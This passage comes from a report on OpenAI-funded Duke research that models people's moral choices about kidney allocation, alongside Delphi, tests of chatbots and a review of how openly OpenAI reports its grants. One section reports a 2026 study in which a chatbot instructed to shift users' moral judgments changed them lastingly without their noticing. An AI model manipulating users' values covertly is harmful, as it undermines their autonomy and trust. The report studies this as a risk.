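- The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.84), or about 30%.

The model therefore predicts that 70% of people would give the kidney to the older patient. The separate weights in the table give A a slightly better chance, 34% instead of 30%. The predictions differ because, in the feature version, each fact changes a patient's score by the same amount, whatever else is true of that patient.

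That assumption can fail badly. For example, many people would count having five children in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if a court had convicted the patient of child abuse. In a 2025 study published during the award, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues question whether such simple models capture how people decide.

### Testing on new choices

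A model should be tested on choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay how this would work for one person. The person makes 30 to 50 choices, the computer fits a model to them, and the model predicts the person's answers to ten new questions. If the researchers adjust the model to correct its mistakes, they need ten more questions for the next test.

Ten questions are too few to judge a model of a single person. Guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so researchers need longer tests or many participants. When the team demonstrated an early version at a computer science conference, it beat chance but "not as well as we would have hoped", Sinnott-Armstrong said. Freedman and colleagues reported no test on unseen choices. Their weights summarise 289 people's choices, but it isn't clear how well the weights would predict anyone else's.

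Beating chance is also a low standard. When the two patients in the 2020 study differed in age, participants chose the 30-year-old about 84% of the time. Always picking the younger patient would predict those choices far better than guessing. A more complex model is worth having only if it beats simple rules like this one.

### Combining people's models

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one model, which hides how people differ. A 60% prediction for option A could mean that 60% of people always choose A, or that every person chooses A 60% of the time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which reuses the Duke team's data, addresses this by modelling preferences that differ between people.

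Researchers can also fit a separate model for each person and count each model's choice as a vote. Suppose three people's models give a 55%, 55% and 5% chance of choosing patient A. A wins the vote by two to one, but the average chance of choosing A is about 38%, so averaging would give the kidney to B. Averaging takes into account how close each decision was, which voting doesn't, but it also lets one decided person outweigh two who are almost undecided. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that it isn't clear which way of combining models is best.

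### Breaking ties between transplants

The 2020 study used its pooled weights only to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. A computer program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may allow the same number. For example, one patient might be able to swap with either of two others, but not with both. The standard program chooses among tied sets arbitrarily.

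Freedman and colleagues had their program solve the problem twice. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, counting every patient equally. Among the sets of that size, it then chose the one whose patients had the highest total weight. The program therefore never gave up a transplant to help a favoured patient. The researchers considered such a trade inappropriate because their survey hadn't asked anyone to weigh one patient against two.

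They compared the two programs in 20 five-year simulations. Both programs matched about 62% of patients. But with the weights, healthy 30-year-olds who rarely drank were matched nearly twice as often as 70-year-olds who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. Almost all of the difference was among patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O or a donor with type AB.

The researchers then replaced the weights with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The matches barely changed, so the ranking of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights. At least for tie-breaking, the hospital would need to know only which patients people prefer.

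Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not have been representative of the public and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real system would also need to distinguish more than two ages.

### Correcting judgments with a "moral GPS"

If people make choices out of ignorance or prejudice, a model fitted to those choices will reproduce the same errors. The Duke team therefore wants to predict what people would choose if they were better informed and less biased. From 2018 to 2020, Schaich Borg directed an earlier project with the same aim, funded by a $205,147 grant from Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's page, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, lists ignorance, confusion and partiality as the faults the project was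 meant to reduce.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest ways to measure each fault:

- **Ignorance:** give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change.
- **Confusion:** describe patients with three, six or nine features and see whether people suddenly give one feature much more weight when there are more to consider.
- **Partiality:** leave out features that participants themselves say should not count, and check whether other features are standing in for them.

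A computer could then adjust its predictions to remove these effects. US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar argument in 1972, when he claimed that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct only what people themselves regard as mistakes. They treat the corrected judgment as evidence of what is right, not as a definition of it.

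They compare the result to satellite navigation, which drivers often trust over their own sense of direction. Schaich Borg calls her version a "moral GPS". Users would train a model of their own moral judgments while calm, inspect it, and correct it where it seemed wrong. Later, when tired or under pressure, they could use it to predict what they would think if they were calmer. In her slides, she said these systems were still in development and the team was extending its approach to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions.

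The team's book, *Moral AI* (Penguin, 2024), argues that an AI system given only general principles can't reliably resolve conflicts between them, while one that learns only from examples can't easily explain its conclusions, according to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas. The book proposes combining the two approaches, again using kidneys as the example. *The artificial moral advisor*, by Giubilini and Savulescu, proposes a similar aid that would take account of the user's own principles and values.

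A person still makes the decision in all the Duke team's versions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of a surgeon who must choose a kidney recipient at 3 a.m. The surgeon can be more confident if the model selects the same recipient, and has a reason to think again if it selects a different one. Sinnott-Armstrong also told Sergay that a hospital committee with ten cases and one hour could concentrate on the two cases where its judgment differed from the computer's.

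A model that correctly predicts 80% of a committee's considered judgments will disagree with the committee in about two cases out of ten, even if the committee has made no mistakes. A disagreement would therefore be weak evidence that the committee was biased, though the case may still be worth a second look.

Corrected judgments are also harder to test than ordinary predictions. Researchers can check whether a model predicted what a surgeon chose, but they can't observe what the same surgeon would have chosen without ignorance or bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that it may be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to extra facts. Schaich Borg raised with Sergay the concern that people who rely on such a system will lose practice in making moral decisions, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider this danger overblown.

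### Delphi and learning from written verdicts

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and their collaborators released Delphi in October 2021. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, written or labelled by paid online workers, rather than choosing a list of features. A user could type in almost any situation and receive a short verdict. Delphi's verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

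Delphi matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of test examples it hadn't seen in training, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples to learn from. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers included some examples in its instructions. Part of Delphi's lead may therefore come from its training on this kind of question and answer.

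Delphi's accuracy can't be compared directly with that of a kidney model. The situations Delphi judged included "helping a friend", which almost everyone approves of, whereas the Duke team looks for cases in which people's reasons conflict. The workers who supplied Delphi's judgments were mainly white, educated Americans, so Delphi may agree less with other groups.

The public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. It approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and visitors easily got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Within days of the launch, the website carried a disclaimer. By the time *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) was revised, people had sent Delphi more than four million queries.

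Delphi's makers also tested it for bias. They wrote 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often for poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%, which suggests that the rejections partly reflected how the world is rather than how it should be. Delphi also captured little about many cultures. For instance, it labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

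Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems of this kind would be unsafe however accurate they became. A short phrase leaves out facts that could change the verdict. Some of Delphi's training data aren't about morality, such as the judgment that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy. Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's opinions, because societies work out their ethics through debate and dissent. They add that a system that tells people an act is wrong is giving them a moral instruction, whatever its makers intend.

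Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to predict the judgments of a particular group, not to state moral truths. They accept that a system trained only on people's judgments will absorb those people's prejudices. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they want to correct prejudiced judgments with general principles of justice. They retrained Delphi on new judgments about questions it had got wrong, many of them about social justice, and its error rate on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that checks verdicts against explicit rules, such as one against killing, and resolves contradictions between them.

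These changes address the bias but not the objection that a verdict works as an instruction. Delphi could have avoided some of that problem by reporting, for example, that 70% of American participants would call an act wrong. The same objection applies to a moral GPS, which is meant to give advice, but its users could at least see which features led to a prediction and change the model if they disagreed. Such a system is much narrower, though, because a kidney model can't be used for anything outside its list of features, while Delphi could respond to almost any sentence.

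### Testing today's language models

General-purpose chatbots now give moral advice without special training on moral cases. Researchers usually test them by giving the same cases to a model and to people, as Grizzard's team did with its 60 situations. But average and majority answers can hide a great deal, especially when people disagree.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, looked at that disagreement. Dickerson also co-wrote the 2020 kidney study. The team gave nine language models 14 choices between patients that human participants had faced in an earlier study, and ran the full set 60 times with each model. In nine of the choices, the patients differed in only one feature, so the researchers could see how age, drinking or dependents separately affected each model's decisions.

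The models' choices generally matched the human majority's on age and drinking, but often not on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Across all the choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.2% and 6% of answers went against the model's own usual choice or the majority's.

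A model could therefore agree with the majority in every case and still give users a false impression of consensus. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, the models rarely took it, although people often feel undecided in such cases. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, but didn't fully reproduce human uncertainty. The models studied date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

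## What the Duke team found

The Duke team set out to predict people's moral judgments, and much of its published work since then explains why that is hard. People often contradict themselves on difficult cases, and many don't weigh facts the way the team's early model assumed. The newest models correctly predict about nine in ten of a person's choices between kidney patients, which may be close to the best possible score.

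### Publications and their funding

Four papers and a talk from the award period name OpenAI as a funder:

- Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test ways of choosing survey questions.
- Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions up to 20 times.
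- Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they would allocate kidneys, and published the results in April 2025.
- Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that follow people's own decision rules.
- Schaich Borg named OpenAI, along with three other sources of money, in the slides for her talk on moral GPSes.

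The papers' acknowledgments list "OpenAI and Duke" without naming a grant. The money almost certainly came from the "Making Moral AI" award, because the papers closely match its aim. OpenAI has also paid for other work at Duke, but that work is on how scientists do research. In the two 2025 papers, only the authors who work or have worked at Duke acknowledge OpenAI's funding.

The link to OpenAI's funding is weaker for other work. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) uses the Duke team's survey data and has Sinnott-Armstrong as a co-author, but its main text has no funding statement. In *The AI field needs translational Ethical AI research*, Schaich Borg (2022) argued that too little research on AI ethics reaches practice. The article came out two months after the award began, so she probably wrote it before the money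 arrived. Nothing found so far connects OpenAI's money to the team's book, to a 2024 chapter by Lok Chan and others on responsibility and kidneys, or to a 2023 paper by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on the stability of moral judgments.

The project may have produced more papers, since Jana Schaich Borg's Duke University staff profile lists only selected publications and papers from the project's final year may still be in review.

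Some of the data are older than the award. Sheraz and colleagues' first dataset has timestamps from February and March 2022, and it matches Boerstler and colleagues' first study in the number of people recruited and the facts about each patient. OpenAI therefore probably paid for analysing that survey, but not for running it.

### Inconsistent answers

Researchers usually ask each moral question once and treat the answer as the person's view. Boerstler and colleagues checked whether people gave the same answer when asked again. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

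Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, in a varying order so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition. Another two were attention checks, in which the transplant would supposedly shorten one patient's life. The researchers analysed answers only from people who gave at least 300, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

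For each repeated pair, they counted how often a person chose the patient whom that person chose more often overall. In easy cases, where almost everyone agreed, the figure was at least 99%. In the four cases that divided people, it was between 86% and 90%. (The paper's abstract puts the inconsistency in such cases at 10–18%, but its tables show 10–14%.)

In one of the hard cases, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years and one who would gain 20 years and had waited three. The first was underweight and supported an elderly relative. The second was obese, supported nobody and would be able to work longer hours. The first patient received 53% of all choices, and participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

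Inconsistency on this scale limits how well any model can do. Suppose a person has a settled view on every pair but gives the opposite answer by chance one time in ten. If researchers ask a question twice, the answers differ when exactly one of them has flipped:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The person therefore contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated questions. A model that captured all their settled views would match only 90% of their answers on average, because it couldn't predict the slips, and no model could do better. On the ten-question test that Sinnott-Armstrong described, even this ideal model would match all ten answers only about 35% of the time.

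Boerstler and colleagues compared each answer with the person's usual choice, so their 10–14% corresponds to the one in ten in this example, not to the 18%. Even the best possible model of each person would therefore match only about 86–90% of answers in the hard cases. The true maximum may be slightly lower, because the measure slightly overstates people's consistency. Someone who chose 20 answers by tossing a coin would, on average, appear to make their "usual choice" 59% of the time rather than 50%.

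Researchers can partly avoid the limit by predicting a person's settled view instead of each answer. If slips are independent and happen one time in ten, the majority of three answers gives the settled view 97% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days before basing policy on the answers, at least where the stakes are high and the choice is close.

The team also looked for causes of the inconsistency. Rushing doesn't seem to be one, since people took longer over their inconsistent answers in the second study's hard cases. Having more facts to compare made no clear difference either. The best explanation was that some choices were close, as people wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for anyone building a model, because close calls also reveal the most about how a person trades one fact against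 another.

A person might waver because they are indifferent, and their underlying view could still be stable. The researchers point out that the two patients would still care about the result.

In a second analysis, they fitted a separate model to each session and had it choose between every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of different people, each fitted to all of one person's sessions, agreed on about 74%. The gap is small, but the comparison is uneven because the single-session models had less data to learn from.

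Boerstler and colleagues checked how much this mattered by simulating people who always followed fixed rules. Models from different sessions still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. The researchers took the remaining gap of seven to nine points as evidence that real people change how they make decisions from one day to the next. Random mistakes could also explain part of the gap, since the simulated people never made any.

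### Choosing which questions to ask

Fitting a model to one person takes many questions, and people get tired. Active learning is a way to ask fewer by having the computer select each new question based on the answers so far. If someone has picked the younger patient five times in a row, another question about age would add little, so the next one might be about waiting time.

Keswani and colleagues compared two active-learning methods with choosing questions at random. They used simulated people, each with a known set of weights on 3 to 15 facts, so they could measure exactly how well each method recovered the person's views. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested the resulting model on 1,000 new pairs.

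Active learning beat random questions while the simulated people's views stayed the same. The researchers then made those views change partway through, as a real person's might when they start to consider only waiting time. With five facts per patient and an early change, the better of the two active learning methods soon recovered. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions based on earlier answers that no longer reflected the person's views.

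The results also depended on the source of the inconsistency. The better method kept its advantage when simulated people had fixed weights but made errors on close calls. Active learning was rarely better than asking questions at random when people's weights varied from one question to the next.

Real people's wavering on close calls fits fixed weights with occasional slips, but the differences between sessions suggest that their weights may also change. Until researchers know which is more common, they can't be sure that active learning will reduce the number of questions they need to ask. A survey could count a person's first answers less, but its designers would need to know in advance that those answers were unreliable. The team has not yet published a test of these methods on human participants.

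Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the model had the wrong form, for example when a simulated person followed if-then rules but the model assumed a weighted sum.

### How people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024, partly to learn whether real people add up weights. They asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which facts about patients should count, then explained their choices in three pairs of patients. The researchers tailored the first pair to each person so that two facts the person cared about favored different patients. They took the other two pairs from the cases on which people had wavered in the earlier surveys.

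Half of the participants treated at least one fact in a way that a fixed weight can't represent. Several considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others cared about waiting time mainly once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

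The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Two people said that a patient's children should count only if the children or the patient were young. When a choice was hard, some participants decided by the single fact that mattered most to them, while others gave each patient points.

People could also agree that a fact mattered but disagree about why. Some favoured patients who had waited longest because their need was more urgent, some because they had suffered longer, and some because it was their turn. All three reasons lead to the same choice in most pairs, but not when one patient has waited eight years in fairly good health and another has waited one year but is close to death. A model trained only on ordinary pairs could not identify which reason a person held.

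Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while they were discussing it. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information could change their answer. A survey of people like these may record views that are still forming.

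Most participants thought that adding up weighted facts described their method fairly well, but they couldn't say what the weights were. This supports the team's practice of inferring the weights from choices. However, the explanations people gave in the interviews may not be the real causes of their choices, and three pairs are too few to check those explanations against the choices.

### Models that follow people's own rules

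Cousins and colleagues tried to build these habits into a model. Theirs works in two steps. It first converts each fact about a patient into points, using a rule it has learned for that person. It then adds up the points and compares the two patients. If h_1, h_2 and so on are the rules for each fact, a patient's score is:

s = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + …

The logistic function from the team's earlier model then converts the difference between two patients' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other.

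In that model, every h multiplied the fact by a fixed weight, so a second dependent always added as much as the first. In the new one, an h can have almost any shape, as long as it never switches between rising and falling. For example, it can jump between zero and one dependent and then stay flat.

Suppose patient A has two dependents and has waited three years, while patient B has one dependent and has waited four. Each year of waiting is worth 0.5 points.

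- If every dependent is worth 1 point, A scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and B scores 1 + 2 = 3. The model gives A a 62% chance.
- If having any dependents is worth 1 point, A scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and B still scores 3. A's chance falls to 38%.

The model can also let the rule for one fact depend on another, as some of the people in the interviews did.

Cousins and colleagues prove that a model of this form follows from a few assumptions about how people choose. One is that the order of the patients shouldn't affect the choice. Another is that the probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. They acknowledge that people sometimes violate such assumptions, so the model may be a better description of how a person would ideally decide than of how they actually do.

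They tested it on data from 55 of the people in the earlier surveys and on five simulated people whose rules they had written. For each person, they fitted the models to 70% of the choices and tested them on the other 30%.

| Model | First survey (15 people) | Second survey (40 people) | Simulated people (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression, which uses fixed weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
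| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the new model was hardly more accurate than fixed weights. One reason may be that both were already close to the highest accuracy possible. People in the second survey gave their usual answer to the repeated questions 93% of the time on average, so a model that is right 90% of the time has little room to improve. The 93% figure is only a rough guide to the limit, because the researchers deliberately made half of the repeated questions hard. But if several models are close to the limit, their accuracy can't show which best represents how people think.

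The stronger argument for the two-step model is that people can read its rules. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns and was two points less accurate. The researchers could confirm that the model had found the right rules for the simulated people. They haven't yet asked real participants whether they recognise the rules it found for them, and they say such studies are needed.

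Sheraz and colleagues reached similar accuracy, between 86% and 92%, with standard machine-learning methods. Their single model for the whole group scored within two percentage points of separate models for each person. Many randomly generated pairs are probably easy, so a group model can do well by predicting what almost everyone would say.

### Whether a prediction shows what is right

Even if a perfect model showed that 70% of people would pass over a patient with a criminal record, a hospital would still have to decide whether a record should count at all. Some interviewees wanted serious violent crimes to count, while others called them medically irrelevant or feared that counting them would worsen existing biases.

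The team doesn't claim that its predictions settle such questions. Schaich Borg's moral GPS is meant to show users their own calmer judgments, and she warns that technical tools alone aren't enough to make the use of AI ethical. She also expects people to learn from correcting their own model, which may show them views they didn't know they held. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Machine Morality*, a podcast episode with Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, presents this self-knowledge as a result of their research.

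These replies are reasonable, but they reduce what the team can promise. Such a model can help people apply their values consistently. It may leave a settled prejudice in place, because the person could look at the model and see nothing to correct. The team plans to address this by removing the effects of ignorance and bias, but none of the four papers tests such a correction.

A related objection is that scoring patients assumes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Keswani and colleagues reply that a score can also represent other kinds of reasons. For example, it can lower a patient's priority for past misbehaviour, even if the misbehaviour won't affect how well the transplant works.

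The interviews suggest this reply has limits. Some participants treated fairness as a restriction on what anyone may consider, such as a rule against penalising patients for things they can't control. A scoring system can leave out a fact, but it can't as easily represent a rule that should hold no matter how much good would come from breaking it.

### Whose judgments the models represent

Boerstler and colleagues describe their samples as small, concentrated in the United States and made up of people with no stake in the decisions about kidneys. They expect that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. More than a third of the people they recruited gave too few answers to be included, so the results describe those willing to keep answering.

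Some evidence suggests that the choice of sample matters. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which kidney specialists prioritised medical facts and preferred to leave social ones to policymakers. In another, ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different ways of allocating organs. The Duke researchers interviewed the general public because others had already studied doctors and patients. That is a good reason in a study of how people think, but a hospital would need a more representative sample to use the results.

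*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* criticised the team's 2020 method for combining people's answers into a single set of scores. This assumes that people's preferences are broadly alike, even though the survey answers varied greatly. In the hard case that split participants 53 to 47, a model that made the same prediction for everyone could match at most 53% of answers, while a perfect model of each individual could reach about 86%.

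Averages can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose half of a group scores patients only by dependents, giving one point for each, and the other half only by waiting time, giving one point per year. One patient has four dependents and has just joined the list, a second has none and has waited four years, and a third has three dependents and has waited three years. If the hospital averages the two halves' scores, the third patient wins with 3 points against 2 for each of the others. This may be a sensible compromise, but nobody in the group would have put that patient first, and the average score doesn't show the split.

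The team has mainly responded by modeling each person separately. This works for a personal adviser, but a hospital needs one policy for everybody. Keswani and colleagues suggest developing such a policy through citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to agree. Discussion would also bring out people's reasons, which surveys miss. The team hasn't yet reported trying this.

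### Whether people would defer too much

A moral GPS could also change the judgments it is meant to predict. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chan and other members of the team, in which people's choices about who should get a kidney varied with the feedback they received and its source. If users follow their model's advice and then retrain it on their new choices, it will seem to become more accurate even if they have only become more likely to follow its advice.

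*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) adds to the concern. In the study, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and another four with a neutral chatbot. Their ratings moved in the intended direction only after the persuasive conversations. The effect was stronger at a two-week follow-up, with a Cohen's d of 1.0 to 2.1, where 0.8 counts as large. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

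The study had few participants, and its chatbot tried to change their minds, which a moral GPS would not be designed to do. But the study weakens the case for one possible safeguard, relying on users to notice when a system is influencing them.

In the interviews, one participant liked the idea of following a computer's decision so as to "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, and several said that a person should make the final decision.

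The team replies that users should build, inspect and correct their own models. Schaich Borg says the team is committed to methods that people can interpret. This should help users who inspect their models, but it would help a tired surgeon at 3 a.m. less, since that surgeon is one of the intended users and has the least time to question the tool. An experiment that gave doctors some deliberately wrong recommendations and counted how many they accepted could settle how serious the problem is, but none of the four papers includes one.

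### Code, data and use by OpenAI

Apart from the papers, the award's clearest public product is the code behind Cousins and colleagues' two-step model. They give a public web address for it, and other researchers could use it to check the results or fit the model to their own surveys.

Sheraz's group at the University of Guelph and Cousins and colleagues both used the survey data in work beyond the original study. Neither group announced a public release of the full dataset in its paper. The Duke team also built a website to collect people's choices for research, but it gave no moral advice. No finished version of the moral GPS has turned up.

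The published results are also narrower than the award's stated aim, which covered medicine, law and business. All four papers are about kidneys, and none includes results from the other medical uses the team was extending its approach to.

Nothing in the papers or slides indicates that OpenAI has used the work. None of the four papers has an author from OpenAI or describes a test on the company's models. The methods would also need a lot of adapting to be useful in a product like ChatGPT. They predict one person's choice between two patients from a short list of facts, whereas people describe moral problems to a chatbot in their own words, often without saying which facts matter.

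## How openly the results were reported

OpenAI has not published who received any individual grant in its agentic AI call, how much they got, what they planned to do or what they produced. Outsiders need this information to judge what a grant achieved. It would also help to know what OpenAI required recipients to report and whether it thought the money was well spent, but OpenAI has not published that for any of the grants either. Most of the public information about the Duke award comes from tax returns, the university and the researchers.

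### The two grants on six measures

In the table below, "not disclosed" means OpenAI must have the information but hasn't made it public. "Not found" means searches turned up nothing and the information may not exist. For example, OpenAI knows whom it chose in the agentic AI call, but it may never have assessed their work.

| | The agentic AI call | The Duke award |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Not disclosed | Disclosed in tax returns and by Duke |
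| Amounts | Only the range of $10,000 to $100,000; the rest not disclosed | $666,666 in tax returns; $1 million in Duke's press release |
| Project descriptions | Not disclosed | Three words in a tax return; one sentence quoted from the press release |
| Outputs | Not found | Four papers and a talk, disclosed by the researchers |
| Reporting duties | None in the call; any later agreements not disclosed | Not disclosed |
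| OpenAI's own assessment | Not found | Not found |

The Duke award was reported much more openly, but OpenAI deserves little of the credit. Duke issued the press release, and the researchers named their funder in their papers. The law required OpenAI's nonprofit to list its payments, and beyond that, OpenAI just pointed a reporter to the press release when he asked.

### OpenAI's other research grants

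OpenAI reported far more about its 2023 programme on democratic inputs, which it launched seven months before the agentic AI call. It required each of the ten teams to test a prototype with at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October, and release any code under an open-source licence. The teams also presented their work at a demo day, and OpenAI posted a recording with a list of the speakers.

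OpenAI then published its own account, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which covers the work of all ten teams and links to their code. It includes some lessons that were awkward for the company. Several teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, which could make the public seem keener on OpenAI's products than it is. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news site, had trouble transcribing discussions in Filipino languages with tools such as Whisper, OpenAI's own speech-recognition system. Many teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next, much as the Duke team later found with choices between kidney patients.

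Outsiders can check OpenAI's figures against recipients' own announcements. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences reported in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development* that its team received $110,000 and was one of ten chosen from over 800 proposals. OpenAI reported grants of $100,000 each and nearly 1,000 applications. Neither explains the differences.

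OpenAI published its account on 16 January 2024, four days before the agentic AI call closed. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who wrote it, also contributed to the white paper on agents, so inexperience can't explain the lack of a similar account for the agent grants.

The cybersecurity programme is somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program* set aside $1 million for awards in steps of $10,000, paid in cash, API credits or the equivalent. A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described eight of the funded projects. It didn't give the amounts awarded or say how many other projects there were, so the eight could be typical or the best.

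Most of those descriptions cover what the researchers hoped to do. One exception is Mithril Security, a company that had already released software that hides users' data from AI providers. Two of the eight projects involved AI agents. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz was designing agents that respond to network intruders, and one at MIT was testing agents on hacking exercises. OpenAI's list makes it easier to distinguish their papers from any that came out of the agentic AI call.

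OpenAI did not promise in its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, to name the winners or publish their results. Outsiders know some of the recipients only from the nonprofit's tax return. OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, so some of the money missing from that return may have come from him.

Like the call for agent grants, the call for mental health grants did not require researchers to make their results public, though it suggested outputs such as papers, datasets and sample conversations. In a January 2026 update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI said it had received more than 1,000 entries and notified the winners, but it did not name them there.

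Seven months later, OpenAI named all 14 winners of its policy grants, chosen from more than 400 applicants, and described each project. The winners share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in API credits. OpenAI didn't say how much each project would get, but it often specified what the recipients would produce. For example, the Tax Foundation is to write a white paper comparing ways to tax an economy transformed by AI. OpenAI expects the results in 2027, and anyone will be able to check whether that paper has appeared.

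The newest call, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), has the most detailed reporting rules. It offered $5 million in grants of up to $1 million each. Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report on their methods, results and limitations. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it, so a team could report to the company that ChatGPT harmed teenagers without telling the public. OpenAI also asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest, and one of its criteria is whether a project would produce trustworthy findings even if they were bad for AI companies.

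| Programme and opening date | Winners named by OpenAI | Amount for each project | Reporting duty in the call | Lessons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic inputs, May 2023 | All 10 | $100,000 | Public report and open-source code | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, 2023 | 8, out of an unknown number | Not disclosed | Priority for applicants with a plan to share | No, only project descriptions |
| AI agents, December 2023 | None | Not disclosed | None stated | Not found |
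| Superalignment, December 2023 | 14 grants in the 2024 tax return | In the tax return | None stated | Not found |
| Mental health, December 2025 | None on the call's pages | Not disclosed | None stated | Not found |
| Policy ideas, April 2026 | All 14 | Not disclosed | Results due in 2027 | Too early |
| Teen development, September 2026 | Not found | Not found | Interim and final reports to OpenAI | Too early |

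OpenAI's openness about grant results has varied, without steady improvement. The oldest of the seven programmes, from 2023, was the most open. It had a full list of winners, firmly required them to report, and made the reports public. The mental health grants, two years after the agentic AI call, were reported in as little detail as that call. Of the two 2026 calls, one has a full list of winners and the other firmly requires recipients to report. Both improve on the agentic AI call, but neither yet matches the 2023 programme.

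### How an outside funder does it

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, keeps a public database of its grants, with fields for the title, recipient, subject, amount and date. Of 25 entries from around early 2025, six are for sums within the agentic AI call's range, including $70,000 to Epoch AI for improving a mathematics test and $20,000 in prizes for a competition on AI agents. One is for only $18,548.

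The organisation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The University of Waterloo, a recipient, announced in *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) that the grant provides $412,500 over two years for work that could make agents safer. Readers can compare that team's later papers with what the funder paid for.

The database sets a modest standard. Of the six measures, it covers recipients and amounts, though one of its 25 entries has no amount. It gives each project's title rather than a full description, and it doesn't list papers or judge whether the project succeeded. The same level of detail about the agent grants would still answer most of the open questions about who received them.

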